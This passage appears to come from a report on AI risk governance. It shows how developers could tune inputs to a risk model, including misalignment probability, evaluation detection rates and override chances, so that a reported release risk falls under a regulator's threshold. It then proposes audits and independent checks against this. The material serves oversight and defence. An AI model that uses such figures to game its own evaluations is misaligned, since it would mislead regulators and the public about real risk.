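NASA's managers still had their estimate of 1 in 100,000 after the analyses stopped. It was wrong by a factor of more than a thousand, but because it was a number, the physicist Richard Feynman could compare it with the engineers' estimates after Challenger and show how unrealistic it was. A claim that the shuttle was "very safe" would have been harder to disprove. An explicit judgment is therefore better than a hidden one if outsiders can see the inputs and argue with them. If a company publishes only the total, outsiders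 can't check it, and the number may persuade people more than it should.

### Tuning the inputs

A company that needs a low risk estimate can also start with the number it wants and work backwards. NASA needed a risk analysis for a shuttle flight that would carry plutonium. The first study found that solid-fuel boosters had failed on about 1 launch in 40, but NASA decided to assume a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000. An Air Force review quoted by Jones found that the study had disregarded its own data and assigned risk levels "apparently per sponsor direction".

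The worked model would be just as easy to adjust. Suppose a regulator allows a risk of at most 3%, and a company under both pressures has a risk of 5.6%. Its analysts make these changes:

| Input | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a candidate is misaligned | 10% | 7% |
| Detection by a full evaluation | 80% | 85% |
| Detection by a shortened evaluation | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of shortening on a tight schedule | 70% | 60% |
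| Chance of an override under a strong incentive | 25% | 15% |

Every new value lies within the range used in the sensitivity analysis, and someone could make a plausible case for each. Together they halve the estimate to 2.8%, although the company has changed nothing about how it tests or releases its models. This could happen without dishonesty if the analysts examine the inputs more critically when the answer is too high and stop when it becomes acceptable.

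A company could guard against this by setting the inputs before an evaluation begins and keeping every earlier version. An auditor could then check whether the revisions nearly always lower the estimate, since new evidence should sometimes raise it. If increases and decreases were equally likely, the chance that ten independent revisions would all lower the estimate is about one in a thousand.

Who does the checking also matters. Workshop participants warned against letting an organisation audit a developer it had previously sold services to. Some wanted developers to build the basic risk model and outsiders to challenge it with independent information. Jackson and colleagues also list random assignment of evaluators as a subject for research, since it would give developers less opportunity to pick friendly ones.

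Outsiders could check some of the model's inputs. They could test a company's claimed detection rate by planting their own flaws, and compare its claims about shortened evaluations with its logs. The chance of misalignment is the easiest input for a company to adjust in its favor, because nobody can measure it directly and halving it halves the reported risk. A regulator could set one value for all developers, so that a company could lower its reported risk only by changing inputs that someone else can check.
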